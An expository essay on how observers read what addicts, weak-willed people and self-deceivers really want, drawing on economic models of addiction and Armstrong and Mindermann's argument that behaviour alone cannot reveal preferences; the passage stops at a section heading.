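# What do they really want? Disputed readings of addiction, weakness of will and self-deception

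## Three people whose wants are disputed

In addiction, weakness of will and self-deception, what a person does fails to match what he says about himself. An addict says that he wants to stop, but carries on. A weak-willed person judges one course of action better but takes another. A self-deceiver holds or professes a belief against strong evidence because some desire or emotion favours it. Philosophers have argued about such people since antiquity, and economists, psychologists and neuroscientists now study them too. Observers usually agree about what the person does but disagree about what he wants.

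Two publications from 1988 explain smoking in opposing ways. In May, the Surgeon General of the United States issued a report that described smoking as compulsive behaviour, driven by urges that could defeat repeated attempts to quit. Three months later, the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published a model of the "rationally addicted" smoker, who knows that he will probably be smoking for some time and plans accordingly. Harris, Gerstenblüth and Triunfo (2018) discuss the two publications together in *The cigarette smoker as two-self economic man*, and add that economists still lack convincing proof of Becker's model. The two publications give different readings of the same smoker, meaning that they assign him different wants, beliefs and errors to explain what he does and says.

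### The smoker, the student and the owner

A forty-five-year-old man smokes a pack a day and lights his first cigarette within an hour of waking. He tells his wife and his doctor that he wants to quit, and he has tried four times. He buys single packs, although a carton would cost him less. On one reading, he wants to quit but craving overcomes him. On another, he wants to smoke. He knows the risk, thinks the pleasure is worth it, and tells his wife and doctor what they want to hear. The economist Thomas Schelling instead described such a smoker as two people, "one who wants clean lungs and long life and another who adores tobacco", each struggling for control.

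Real smokers are much like this one. Harris and his colleagues studied 97 regular smokers at a university in Uruguay. 94% agreed that smoking causes lung cancer, and 60% had a cigarette within an hour of getting up. Many said they would not get the diseases shown on the warning labels; others covered the packs or looked away. The researchers also showed them pairs of packs with different warnings and asked which was less risky for their health. All 97 answered consistently. For example, a smoker who ranked a picture of a boot crushing cigarettes as less risky than a corpse, and the corpse as less risky than a mouth ulcer, also ranked the boot as less risky than the ulcer. Harris and his colleagues count this as rational choice in the face of addiction and use Schelling's idea of two selves to explain it. But the task tested only judgments of danger, which can be consistent whether a smoker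 wants to quit, wants to smoke or is divided, so the experiment doesn't rule out any of the three readings.

The student has a thesis chapter due in six weeks. Every morning she means to write, and by noon she has cleaned the kitchen and answered her mail instead. Perhaps she wants the chapter written and acts against her own judgment. Perhaps she does not much want the degree, which was her parents' idea, and the clean kitchen is better evidence of what she wants than her plan to write. A friend might say that nothing is wrong, because she knows she works best close to a deadline and is sensibly waiting until then.

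The owner runs a furniture shop. He insists that the business is sound, but he has not opened the accounts since spring and keeps the bank's letters in a drawer. He may believe what he says and hate paperwork. He may suspect that the shop is failing and want to avoid proof. Or he may know that it is failing and be hiding this from his staff and creditors, in which case he is deceiving them and not himself. His case is harder than the smoker's in one respect, because observers have to settle what he believes before they can say what he wants.

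### How people ordinarily tell what someone wants

People usually have no trouble telling what someone wants. Folk psychology, also called theory of mind, is the set of capacities we use every day to explain people by their beliefs, wants and feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) distinguishes these capacities from a theory of behaviour that many philosophers and cognitive scientists believe is stored in the brain and underlies them. The three cases assume only that people have the capacities.

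The central rule is what philosophers call the practical syllogism: if someone wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, he will take the action. *The practical other* gives the example of a listener who hears someone's stomach groan, infers that the person wants food, assumes the person knows there is some in the cafeteria, and predicts that he will go there. Observers also use the rule in reverse to infer a want from an action, but then they have to assume what the person believes. According to *Theory of mind*, a review of the research, children as young as six months form expectations about how people interact with one another and with objects, and people generally assume that others act in line with their beliefs and goals.

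People infer what others want from quite thin evidence. Participants in *Theory of mind on demand* attributed mental states to friends and relatives and gave their reasons. One thought a best friend prefers blonde women because all his girlfriends were blonde. Another thought a mother finds tattoos ugly because she does not want them herself. A woman can decline a tattoo and still admire other people's, and the participant was filling that gap with what they already knew about mothers. People also base further inferences on such inferences, using a relative's values to guess at her intentions.

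Feelings are another cue to what someone wants. Observers have what *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* calls an intuitive theory of emotion, meaning beliefs about the causes and effects of emotions such as anger and happiness. These beliefs depend on the observer's own history and may be wrong about how emotions work.

Regret comes last and often carries the most weight. In the *Normative assumptions* post on emotions and narratives, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), distinguishes regret over an outcome from regret over one's own action. Someone who regrets an outcome reveals what he wanted. Someone who says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it" also reveals that he thinks he was irrational, so his regret is evidence about both his wants and his errors.

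A woman runs for a train, shouts at the guard to wait, looks stricken as the doors close, and says over dinner that she should have left the office earlier. Her actions, words, feelings and later regret are all evidence that she wanted to catch the train, and everyone on the platform would agree.

### Where the cues part company

Economists call two of the cues revealed preference, a ranking of options inferred from what a person chooses, and stated preference, a ranking that he reports when asked. The smoker's revealed preference puts smoking above abstaining, and his stated preference puts abstaining first. His purchases contain evidence for both rankings. He buys cigarettes, but he pays extra for single packs, and the economist Richard Thaler remarked that many smokers do this to hold themselves to a ration. His feelings conflict too, because he craves the cigarette before he lights it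 and is ashamed of it afterwards.

The smoker also has a second-order desire, which is a desire about his own desires. He wants not to want cigarettes, whereas the woman on the platform didn't mind wanting to catch the train. An observer who treats the second-order desire as decisive will say that the smoker really wants to quit. But he could equally be a man who wants cigarettes and has the common wish to be a different sort of person.

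The student's conduct conflicts with what she says she wants, and she regrets it every evening. Her trouble is usually called weakness of will, which most philosophers define as acting against one's own better judgment (akrasia in Greek) and some define as giving up a resolution too easily. She can be weak-willed by one definition and not the other. Suppose that at eleven she persuades herself that the chapter can wait until tomorrow. From then on she is acting in line with her judgment, so she is weak-willed only by the second definition. If her friend is right about deadlines, she is not weak-willed by either definition, and her evening regret is a habit that means little.

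The *Normative assumptions* post on regret gives a small example. A person receives either a sword or an iPhone, at even odds, and says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone. If observers assume that expressions of regret are truthful, they can conclude that he values the sword more. They still cannot conclude that he is rational, because a man who wanted the sword, wanted to lie about it, and bungled the lie would say the same thing. Nobody would seriously propose this of a friend, but ruling it out takes an extra assumption about people. The truthfulness assumption also has exceptions. Someone thanking a beloved but formal relative for a present will sound pleased whatever it is. One commenter on the post imagined a "hyperregret disorder" whose sufferers regret every choice they make, so that their regret carries no information about what they want, and the student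 might have a mild form of it.

The owner expresses no regret about leaving the accounts unopened, because he would first have to admit what is in them. He speaks confidently and, as far as anyone can tell, sincerely, but his conduct gives observers reason to doubt him. He hides the bank's letters and snaps at his wife when she mentions them. A man who was sure of good figures would have little reason to hide the letters, although people who merely hate paperwork also behave this way.

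In the post on emotions and narratives, Armstrong finds that asking people more carefully what they want moves the difficulty up one level. People lie, mislead and hold biased views of themselves, so an investigator would want to know which of their statements to trust. If he asks them that as well, he is relying on more statements of the same kind, and "I want to quit, and I really mean it" is not much better evidence than "I want to quit". If he asks other people, he is using one group's biases to judge another's.

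### Agreement among humans as an anchor

In 2019 Armstrong proposed building on people's ordinary ability to interpret one another. *Humans interpreting humans* begins with three statements. Someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you. Someone who is drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans. Someone close to you who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. Without needing a brain scan, most people accept all three, including the person being described.

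Armstrong's explanation is that evolution is lazy. Different people use the same kind of mental machinery to assess one another, and each of them turns much the same machinery on himself. Let E(H, K) stand for the wants and errors that a person H attributes to a person K. The claim is then that, for another observer J,

E(H, K) ≈ E(J, K) ≈ E(K, K).

Two observers reach roughly the same view of K, and K roughly shares it. Armstrong proposes to use this agreement as the starting point for working out what K wants. If an observer, H, and K are both human, H's model of K's preferences and rationality is evidence about what they actually are.

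Armstrong calls this a normative assumption, meaning a premise about what counts as a want or an error that the interpreter must add because behaviour cannot supply it. He needs one because he had already proved that behaviour alone does not determine a person's preferences. Ordinary judgments contain many such premises that nobody notices. The statement about the drunk, for example, treats his conduct as a failure to pursue what he wants, but an observer could have said that drink gives him new wants and that he pursues them rather well. Armstrong takes another example from the study of anchoring, in which people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. People call this a bias. If the seller had instead flattered or insulted the buyers and the price had moved by as much, Armstrong would hesitate to call it a bias, and if the whole exchange were being broadcast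 to the public, he would call the buyers perfectly rational. The change in behaviour is the same each time, but people's stories about themselves allow for a genuine want in some of these situations and not in others. People call small, isolated preferences quirks or compulsions, and feel they could lose them without losing any part of themselves. Observers who describe the smoker's craving this way have more or less decided already that it isn't what he really wants.

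Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, drew a stronger conclusion. He argued that a person's having certain preferences is an interpretation somebody adopts for a purpose, and "is not a fact about the world". He borrows the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To take Dennett's intentional stance is to treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett uses the stance for prediction, whereas Armstrong aims to find out what people want in order to give it to them. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. The Surgeon General and Becker, for example, could both have predicted that a smoker would smoke tomorrow morning, while disagreeing about what the smoker wanted.

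A reader called Veedrac objected that it is more natural to suppose that a person competently pursues good ends than that they pursue bad ends and reliably achieve the opposite. Armstrong replies that this is more natural to humans, who are innately equipped to see each other that way. People once found "Thor is angry" a simpler explanation of lightning than electromagnetism for the same reason, though it is far more complicated for anyone without that equipment. He says an AI system that predicted human behaviour perfectly could conclude that people are fully rational without being wrong.

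One can accept the anchor and reject this. A commenter on the regret post pointed out that Armstrong takes anti-realism for granted, and that a realist could give the same account. For the realist, shared judgments are evidence of wants that exist whether or not anyone interprets them, much as agreement among witnesses is evidence of what happened. The dispute matters most when people's judgments conflict. A realist can then say that one of them is mistaken, whereas on Armstrong's view there may be nothing to be mistaken about until somebody chooses a further assumption.

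*Humans interpreting humans* concedes that people's agreement in interpreting one another "is not perfect, by any means" and varies between cultures, between individuals and within one individual. The three cases show where it breaks down. With the smoker, E(H, K) and E(J, K) can differ, since his doctor and his tobacconist may read him differently, and his own view of himself changes between breakfast and the evening. With the owner, his wife and his accountant may agree entirely, while E(K, K), his reading of himself, differs from theirs. The proposal makes other people's models informative but gives no rule for weighing them against his. Experiments would be needed to find out how far observers actually diverge. Shared folk psychology is still a useful anchor, because it rules out nearly every conceivable reading of these people. Nobody supposes that the smoker smokes in order to get cancer,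 or that the owner hides the letters to collect the envelopes. But it leaves two or three readings and doesn't help choose among them.

### What depends on the reading

A doctor who thinks the smoker wants to quit will offer medication and treat a relapse as a reason to try again. If she thinks he wants to smoke, she should tell him the risks and then respect his decision. The owner resembles a patient who insists that he feels fine and never collects his test results. Whether the doctor should press the patient to hear the results depends partly on whether he wants to be well or to avoid the news.

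For a legislator, the issue is whom a cigarette tax helps. If smokers weigh the pleasure against the danger and choose the pleasure, the tax charges them for something they want, and its defenders must point to the harm smoking does to others. If smokers want to quit but fail, the tax may help the smokers themselves.

Anyone who builds a system to serve people's wishes has to include some reading of what those wishes are, knowingly or not. An assistant that learns from the smoker's past purchases will keep ordering his cigarettes. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that systems learning from human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. Armstrong's remedy, in *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, is to give the system a human theory of mind, which he expects to be very hard because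 people use theirs without being able to spell it out. A commenter answered that people cannot spell out how they recognise cats either, yet general learning methods handle cat pictures well. Armstrong allowed that such methods might also work for theory of mind, given the right data, but said the preferences themselves would still be vague. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and disputes the field's common assumption that human behaviour is well modelled as an approximate attempt to satisfy preferences.

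Taking people at their word also has drawbacks. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), which compares ways of instructing AI agents, cites evidence that people differ widely in how well they can state their preferences, and that these differences affect the results when an agent acts for them. It finds that information about revealed preferences can reduce this problem. However, the tasks were standard choices under risk, where people have little reason to disown what they picked, unlike the smoker, who disowns his choice about twenty times a day.

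## What formal models can read from behaviour

Economists have turned several readings of the smoker's behaviour into formulas, so we can work out what each reading predicts and where two of them predict the same thing. Suppose a cigarette gives a man pleasure worth 6 tonight and does him harm worth 10 one period later. These numbers only illustrate the models, since nobody can measure such quantities in a real smoker. With the harm counted in full, each cigarette leaves him 4 worse off. Yet every night he smokes and says he is going to quit.

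### A consistent plan to smoke

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, call a smoker rational if he follows a consistent plan that maximises his utility over time. His utility at time t is

u(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)],

where c is his smoking, y is everything else he consumes, and S is a stock that his past smoking has built up in him. The stock grows when he smokes and wears off at a rate d:

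dS/dt = c(t) − d·S(t).

(Becker and Murphy also let him spend money on reducing the stock.) Within his lifetime budget, he picks the path of smoking that gives the largest total

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(t) dt,

where ρ measures how steeply he discounts the future.

A larger stock lowers his well-being and his earnings, so the full price of a cigarette is the shop price plus the money value of the later damage. But a larger stock can also make the next cigarette more attractive. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if smoking more now leads him to smoke more later, which happens when the growing attraction outweighs the rising full price. In the version of the model that they solve, the condition is

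(ρ + 2d)·a > b,

where a is the amount by which past smoking raises the value of the next cigarette and b is the rate at which further additions to the stock become more harmful. People who discount steeply are therefore easier to addict to harmful things.

If an addiction to smoking is strong enough, there is a tipping point below which a person's smoking dwindles to nothing and above which it climbs to a high level and stays there. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke just a little, why strong addictions end abruptly, and why temporary stress in adolescence or at war can leave someone addicted after it ends. They also use it to answer the objection that a rational addict would have to be happy. They reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier if somebody took the drug away.

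The worked example leaves out the stock. Suppose the man discounts steadily, halving the value of everything for each period he has to wait. Tonight's cigarette is worth 6 − 5 = +1. Tomorrow's, seen from today, is worth 3 − 2.5 = +0.5. He smokes tonight, plans to smoke tomorrow, and does so. Taking everything into account, he wants to smoke, and he would give up to 0.5 today to keep tomorrow's cigarette.

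His talk of quitting therefore needs another explanation. He may talk this way to please his wife, or because he wishes cigarettes were harmless. He may even mean it literally, if he expects a stressful job to end and cigarettes to be worth less to him afterwards. But if he made and dropped the same plan every night, with nothing having changed, he would lack the consistency that Becker and Murphy mean by rationality.

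One can also doubt whether a man is rational if he values his future health half as much with each period of delay. Becker and Murphy admit that their concept of rationality is weak and includes people who hardly consider the future at all. They suggest that steep discounting can be reasonable in the old, who have few years left to suffer the consequences, but this reason applies much less to a forty-five-year-old.

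### A plan that he reverses every night

A person with present bias puts extra weight on what happens now, and so reverses his plans when the moment arrives. The usual formula comes from the economist David Laibson:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here u₀ is what the person gets now, δ is the ordinary, steady discount factor, and β is a number below 1 that reduces the value of everything later.

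If β is 0.5 and there is no other discounting, tonight's cigarette is worth 6 − 5 = +1, just as it was for the steady discounter. Tomorrow's cigarette, seen from today, is worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, because the pleasure and the harm both lie in the future and he halves both. So he smokes tonight and plans to quit tomorrow. By tomorrow evening the pleasure is immediate and that cigarette is worth +1, so he smokes it and again plans to quit. He smokes exactly as many cigarettes as the steady discounter and differs only in his plans.

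*Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, adds present bias to Becker and Murphy's approach and distinguishes naive people from sophisticated ones. A naive smoker doesn't foresee his own present bias. He believes that this cigarette is his last, so he would give up nothing to make tomorrow's impossible. A sophisticated smoker knows that tomorrow's cigarette will be worth +1 to him when the time comes. He would give up as much as 2 tonight for a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalises his own later choices. Experimenters have since offered such devices to real smokers. Without one, a sophisticated smoker gains little from his foresight, since tonight's cigarette is still worth +1. If smoking is habit-forming, foresight may even do harm, because a man who is certain that he will relapse tomorrow has less reason to hold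 out tonight.

If a smoker pays for a commitment device, that is good evidence against steady discounting. A refusal to pay is much less informative, because steady discounters and naive smokers both refuse.

Evidence that smokers respond to news about the future also fails to distinguish steady discounting from present bias. By one estimate that Becker and Murphy cite, Americans were smoking 34% fewer cigarettes per head eleven years after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking, in 1964. This counts against the view that most smokers ignore the future. But if a warning raises the harm in the example from 10 to 13, the value of tonight's cigarette falls to 6 − 6.5 = −0.5 for both the steady discounter and the man with present bias, so both stop. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi made the corresponding point about prices in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, where they found that smokers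 cut down after a tax was announced but before it took effect. Such smokers look ahead, but they may still be present-biased.

A man with present bias wants the cigarette this evening, but on every earlier day he wanted his future self to refuse it, and tomorrow, with the pleasure gone and the harm arriving, he will wish he had refused. Economists usually side with the long view, which drops β from the formula and values each cigarette at 6 − 10 = −4. On that view he wants to quit, and β is an error. The argument for it is that a preference that appears only when the packet is within reach looks more like a distortion than a considered judgment. But a man planning his week after breakfast doesn't feel the pull of the evening cigarette and may underrate how much he will enjoy it.

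The formula fits the behaviour equally well whichever of these views is right. Micah Carroll and co-authors remarked in 2024 that work on self-control usually assumes the desirable choice is obvious. Few people object to that assumption about cigarettes, because lung cancer is so bad. The case of the student with the thesis is less clear. If every morning she would rather clean the kitchen that day and write on all the others, it isn't obvious that the writing schedule is what she really wants, especially if the degree was her parents' idea.

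### Bargaining with tomorrow's smoker

The psychiatrist George Ainslie begins from the same reversals, but in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* he writes that economists adopted Laibson's formula more to keep their mathematics tractable than because it fits experience. He prefers a hyperbola, in which the value of a reward is roughly its size divided by one plus a multiple of the delay. Value falls steeply at first and more gently later, without a single sharp drop between now and all later times.

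Ainslie's larger complaint is about how many models explain self-control. They add an extra source of motivation, such as willpower that works like a muscle, or assume that the person puts the temptation out of mind just before choosing. Ainslie wants to explain how someone can keep the cigarette in mind, weigh his best prospects at that moment, and still turn it down.

He answers that a person's successive selves bargain with one another. Tonight's smoker can't control tomorrow's, but he can treat his own choice as a precedent. If he smokes tonight, he can expect to smoke tomorrow for the same reasons. With β at 0.5, tonight's cigarette alone is worth +1, tonight's and tomorrow's together are worth 1 − 2 = −1, and a week of them is worth 1 − 12 = −11. Once he sees himself as choosing for the whole week, he refuses the cigarette without needing extra willpower. Treating the nights as a package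 would not change the steady discounter's choice, because two cigarettes are worth 1 + 0.5 = +1.5 to him.

The bargain is fragile because the outcome he likes best tonight is to smoke now and have all his later selves abstain, which is worth +1, against 0 for abstaining throughout. So he looks for reasons why tonight needn't count, such as a birthday or a dreadful day. If he believes the excuse, he smokes. If the excuses become frequent, he stops believing that he will abstain tomorrow, and then he has no reason to abstain tonight either. This would explain why people who are quitting prefer a rule of no cigarettes to a rule of only a few. A single cigarette plainly breaks the first rule, but almost any cigarette can be allowed under the second.

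*Picoeconomics of Addiction* (2018), also by Ainslie, describes addiction as an apparent paradox of choice that has puzzled scientists for centuries. On the bargaining account, the addict may have no settled want. A smoker wants a cigarette tonight but also wants to be a non-smoker, and what he does depends on whether he sees tonight's choice as being about one cigarette or all of them. When he says "I want to quit", he is partly describing what he wants and partly making an opening offer to his later selves.

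### A cigarette he would rather not be offered

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain the same conflict without dividing the person into successive selves. Their example is a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning but craves a hamburger by lunchtime. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, where nobody will offer her a hamburger, or she can go somewhere else and resist it. What she wants therefore includes what she wants to be offered, and Gul and Pesendorfer study how people rank whole menus. The value of a menu A is

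U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the options on the menu. The function u is the person's commitment utility, which ranks the options as she would if she could fix her choice in advance. The function v measures how tempting each option is. She chooses whatever has the highest sum of u and v. If something more tempting was available, the difference in v is the cost of her self-control.

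A smoker might have a commitment utility of 4 for abstaining and 0 for smoking, and a temptation utility of 0 for abstaining and 5 for smoking. With cigarettes in the house, he smokes, because smoking has a total of 0 + 5 = 5 and abstaining has a total of 4 + 0 = 4. The value of a menu is the highest total on it minus the highest temptation utility on it, so the menu with cigarettes is worth 5 − 5 = 0 to him and the menu without them is worth 4 − 0 = 4. He would pay to keep cigarettes out of the house, even though he smokes them whenever they are there.

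If the temptation were only 3, he would abstain, because abstaining would score 4 and smoking 3. The menu would then be worth 4 − 3 = 1, which is better than smoking but well short of 4, because he has spent the evening resisting. A simple model of present bias cannot account for this man, who never smokes but would still be better off with no cigarettes in the kitchen drawer.

The formula depends on an assumption that Gul and Pesendorfer call set betweenness, which is that combining two menus produces one no better than the better menu and no worse than the worse one. This holds if only the most tempting option matters. They concede that several temptations together might wear a person down more than the strongest of them alone.

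In this model the smoker's preferences don't change between morning and night. He would prefer not to have cigarettes available, but he wants to smoke them when they are, so he is sincere both when he buys them and when he talks of quitting. But Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, showed that the same formula can be rewritten as a costly conflict between two parts of a person, a planner and a doer. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, also report that in finite settings their model covers all the behaviour that present bias can generate. To that extent, whether we describe the smoker as having one set of preferences, two parts or a series of successive selves is a choice of notation.

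The choice has consequences, though. In *Harmful Addiction*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) call consumption compulsive if it differs from what the person would have chosen had he been able to commit himself. They find that taxes on drugs make addicts worse off, while bans may make them better off. In the example, suppose a tax lowers the commitment utility of smoking by 1.5 and leaves the temptation at 5. Smoking now scores 3.5 and abstaining still scores 4, so he quits. But the value of his menu falls from 0 to 4 − 5 = −1, because he now spends every evening fighting a craving that he used to satisfy. For the man with present bias, the same tax lowers the value of tonight's cigarette from +1 to −0.5. He quits too, but on the long view he gains 4 for every cigarette he doesn't smoke. A health minister would see both men respond to the tax in the same way and could not tell from this which of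 them she had helped.

Gul and Pesendorfer can say what is good for the smoker because they assume that his choices among menus reveal it. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, question that assumption. They describe a fully rational person who would be happier without access to candy but never arranges to be without it, because binding herself would mean the unpleasantness of admitting that she is too weak to resist. In simple settings, her choices can't be distinguished from those of someone who naively expects to have no trouble with the candy. A smoker who never throws out his cigarettes could be like either of them, or he could be Becker and Murphy's contented addict.

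### Smoking by mistake

In all the models so far, the smoker does what he most wants at the moment he does it. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, deny this. They start from the premises that addicts often use by mistake, that experience makes them sensitive to cues which trigger the mistake, and that they know this and try to manage it. In a "cold" state, the addict considers all his options and their consequences. In a "hot" state, which a familiar bar or the smell of smoke may set off, he uses the drug whatever his preferences are.

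While he is cold, he decides how to spend the evening and whether he intends to smoke. If he intends to abstain, the value of his plan is

V(s) = u + p·b + δ[(1 − p)·V(s − 1) + p·V(s + 1)].

Here u is the value of the evening itself, b is the immediate benefit of smoking, and δ discounts the future. The chance that cues will push him into the hot state, where he smokes despite his intention, is p. If he intends to smoke, p becomes 1. His level of addiction, s, rises by one step if he smokes and falls by one if he doesn't, within limits. He can reduce p by avoiding places where people smoke, and he can make smoking impossible for a time by going into a clinic, at a cost.

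We can put the cigarette into this model by leaving out discounting and changes in s. A cigarette is then worth 6 − 10 = −4, so the smoker never intends to smoke when he is cold. If p is 0.7, he still smokes on seven nights out of ten and loses an average of 2.8 a night. Staying away from the bar might cut p to 0.2 and the loss to 0.8, so he should be willing to give up as much as 2 a night to do it. He wants to quit even while he is lighting the cigarette. In the model, he can also decide to smoke when he is cold, if the benefit is large enough, and Bernheim and Rangel say outright in *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005) that people sometimes use addictive substances rationally and sometimes by mistake. The same smoker may therefore smoke for different reasons on different nights.

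In *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, a forerunner of their 2004 paper, Bernheim and Rangel (2002) make some of their objections to the other models by listing facts about addicts that a theory should explain. Some alcoholics voluntarily take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink. Becker and Murphy's addict would have no reason to take it, since it only makes one of his options worse. He might go to a clinic to reduce his cravings, but he would prefer one that gave him the drug he is addicted to on request. Gul and Pesendorfer's addict has a reason to bind himself, provided that removing the drug also removes the craving. But many real addicts expect cravings in the clinic and go there for help in not acting on them. Sophisticated present bias explains this well.

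According to Bernheim and Rangel, none of the rival models can account for addicts who describe a choice as a mistake while they are making it. A sophisticated smoker with present bias expects to smoke tomorrow against his present wishes, but he also expects to prefer smoking when the time comes. He would therefore not call it a mistake while lighting the cigarette.

Bernheim and Rangel rely partly on what addicts say, and addicts have obvious motives for disowning what they do. They also rely on evidence about attention. Walter Mischel and his colleagues let children choose between one piece of candy, available at any time, and two pieces if they waited for the experimenter to come back. Children waited significantly longer when the smaller prize was covered. Since a cover doesn't alter the candy, Bernheim and Rangel infer that attention can change what people do without changing what they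 prefer. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that seeing the candy makes it more tempting, so covering it lowered v, the temptation term in their model. The length of a child's wait is consistent with both descriptions. Bernheim and Rangel's model can't be used to settle the question either, because they stipulate that a cigarette smoked in the hot state expresses no preference, and somebody else could call the hot state a brief and very strong preference for smoking.

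### Why a complete record would not settle it

Kőszegi and Rabin argue that collecting more behaviour can't settle the choice between these models, even if people are perfectly rational, because any record of choices is compatible with any claim about which situations make a person better off. Their example is a woman who always picks cake over a painful early death but would be happiest if death were the only thing available. No choice could reveal this about her, because offering her a choice between having options and having none already gives her a way to escape death, and she wants no escape. Nobody believes that such a woman exists, but they rule her out by common sense rather than from her record of choosing cake.

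Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result that does not assume rationality. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives how much he values each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, π, which lists what he does in every situation. All his skill, bias and weakness of will belong to the planner. They suppose that observers already know the whole policy, so watching him longer would teach them nothing. The observers must find the planner and the reward function that produced the policy, a pair for which p(R) = π.

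Too many pairs of planner and reward function fit the same behaviour for that behaviour to show what a person wants. A man who smokes at nine o'clock may be a perfectly rational planner whose reward is 1 for whatever he in fact does and 0 for everything else, in which case he smokes because he wants to. He may instead be an anti-rational planner who always picks the worst option and whose reward is the negative of the first, in which case he dislikes everything he does, including smoking. Or he may have no reward at all, and a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward. Any reward function is compatible with that last planner, so his behaviour does not rule out any want.

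When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces the policy, and this takes only a few more lines of code, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the programs for the three absurd pairs are only a few lines longer than the program for the policy, because "reward him for whatever he does" is a short instruction. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be, and a preference for simplicity gives no reason to reject them.

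Reversing signs also works on sensible readings of behaviour. Suppose the best account of the smoker is that he wants to be healthy but is weak in the evenings. If we reverse the sign of the reward, and reverse the planner to match, the model predicts the same behaviour but describes a man who wants to be ill and pursues illness badly. This account needs only two more minus signs than the first, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a man wants from its exact opposite.

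Mindermann and Armstrong also believe that the sensible pair is much more complicated than the absurd ones, so Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. A sensible account of a person has to include how strong each of his biases is and when it operates, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to include judgments about what counts as a bias, and these can change when an experimenter argues with the person making them. Their claim about complexity is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. The result they prove is also conditional, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair had the shortest description. The proof applies to languages in which simple operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of something, take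 little code.

The theorem shows that anyone who finds out what a smoker wants must be relying on something besides his behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong draw the same conclusion from the fact that people often agree about one another's wants, which they think would be impossible unless people shared normative assumptions. The theorem doesn't show that people have no wants, that nobody can find out what a smoker wants, or that the three absurd smokers are as likely as the sensible one.

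Kőszegi and Rabin ask what one could learn about a woman by assuming that her liking for money doesn't depend on how a coin has landed. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three tails, she does the reverse. She is giving up money to bet against the run, so she evidently believes the gambler's fallacy, that the other side is due. Then, after three heads, she prefers a gamble that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she must prefer four oranges to five apples. The assumption about money lets us identify her mistaken belief, which we then use to infer her taste in fruit. Owain Evans and co-authors have written programs that infer people's biases and preferences together. To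 do the same for the smoker, one would need a choice in which everyone agreed about what he wanted, so that only his errors were in doubt.

Critics have objected that the theorem treats people as if they could be built in any way. Real people, they argue, have a particular structure, and someone who watches them in enough situations will soon discard the absurd readings. Armstrong discusses this objection using an example from poker. Alice is in the last round against Bob and can call or fold. If she calls, she may think she has the better hand and want the money. Or she may think Bob has the better hand and want to lose to him, because she is attracted to him and hopes that winning will put him in a good mood. According to the objection, an observer could tell which reading is right by watching how she responds when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does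 if she glimpses his cards.

Armstrong agrees that this would normally settle the matter, but he says that is because observers already make assumptions about what people are like. An agent could want Bob and still act, in every situation, exactly like a woman who wanted money. Such an agent would not be human as we understand humans, but that understanding is the extra premise the theorem shows we need. He describes the problem as impossible in theory and doable in practice. His reply is correct about the theorem, but it concedes most of what matters to the critics, because people who wonder what a smoker wants don't seriously consider that he might value health and be perfectly anti-rational.

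Armstrong would also look inside the person. The theorem concerns only outputs, and two programs can give identical outputs while working differently. If a brain scan could show the smoker picturing himself without cigarettes and marking that picture as better, it would provide evidence that his policy doesn't contain. One critic answered that somebody would still have to decide which brain processes count as the person's own evaluations. For example, when a man imagines what his wife wants, his brain models her preferences, which aren't his. Reflexes raise a similar problem. Armstrong accepted that further assumptions were necessary and thought they could be found.

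Bernheim and Rangel had already faced this difficulty with the smoker. They had a good deal of evidence from neuroscience that cues affect what an addict attends to. But to conclude that the smoker smokes by mistake, they also had to assume that what he does under the influence of a cue is no guide to what he wants.

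## Philosophical arguments about the addict and the weak-willed

Philosophers argue for and against premises like Bernheim and Rangel's with invented cases. They describe a person in enough detail to remove the doubts that surround real people, invite a verdict such as "he took the drug against his will", and look for a principle that would explain the verdict. Readers who share the verdict have some reason to accept the principle, while those who don't can reject the argument but should then explain what is wrong with other people's reaction. The method is limited because a philosopher can stipulate that an invented addict hates being addicted, but not that a real smoker does.

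### Three addicts with the same craving

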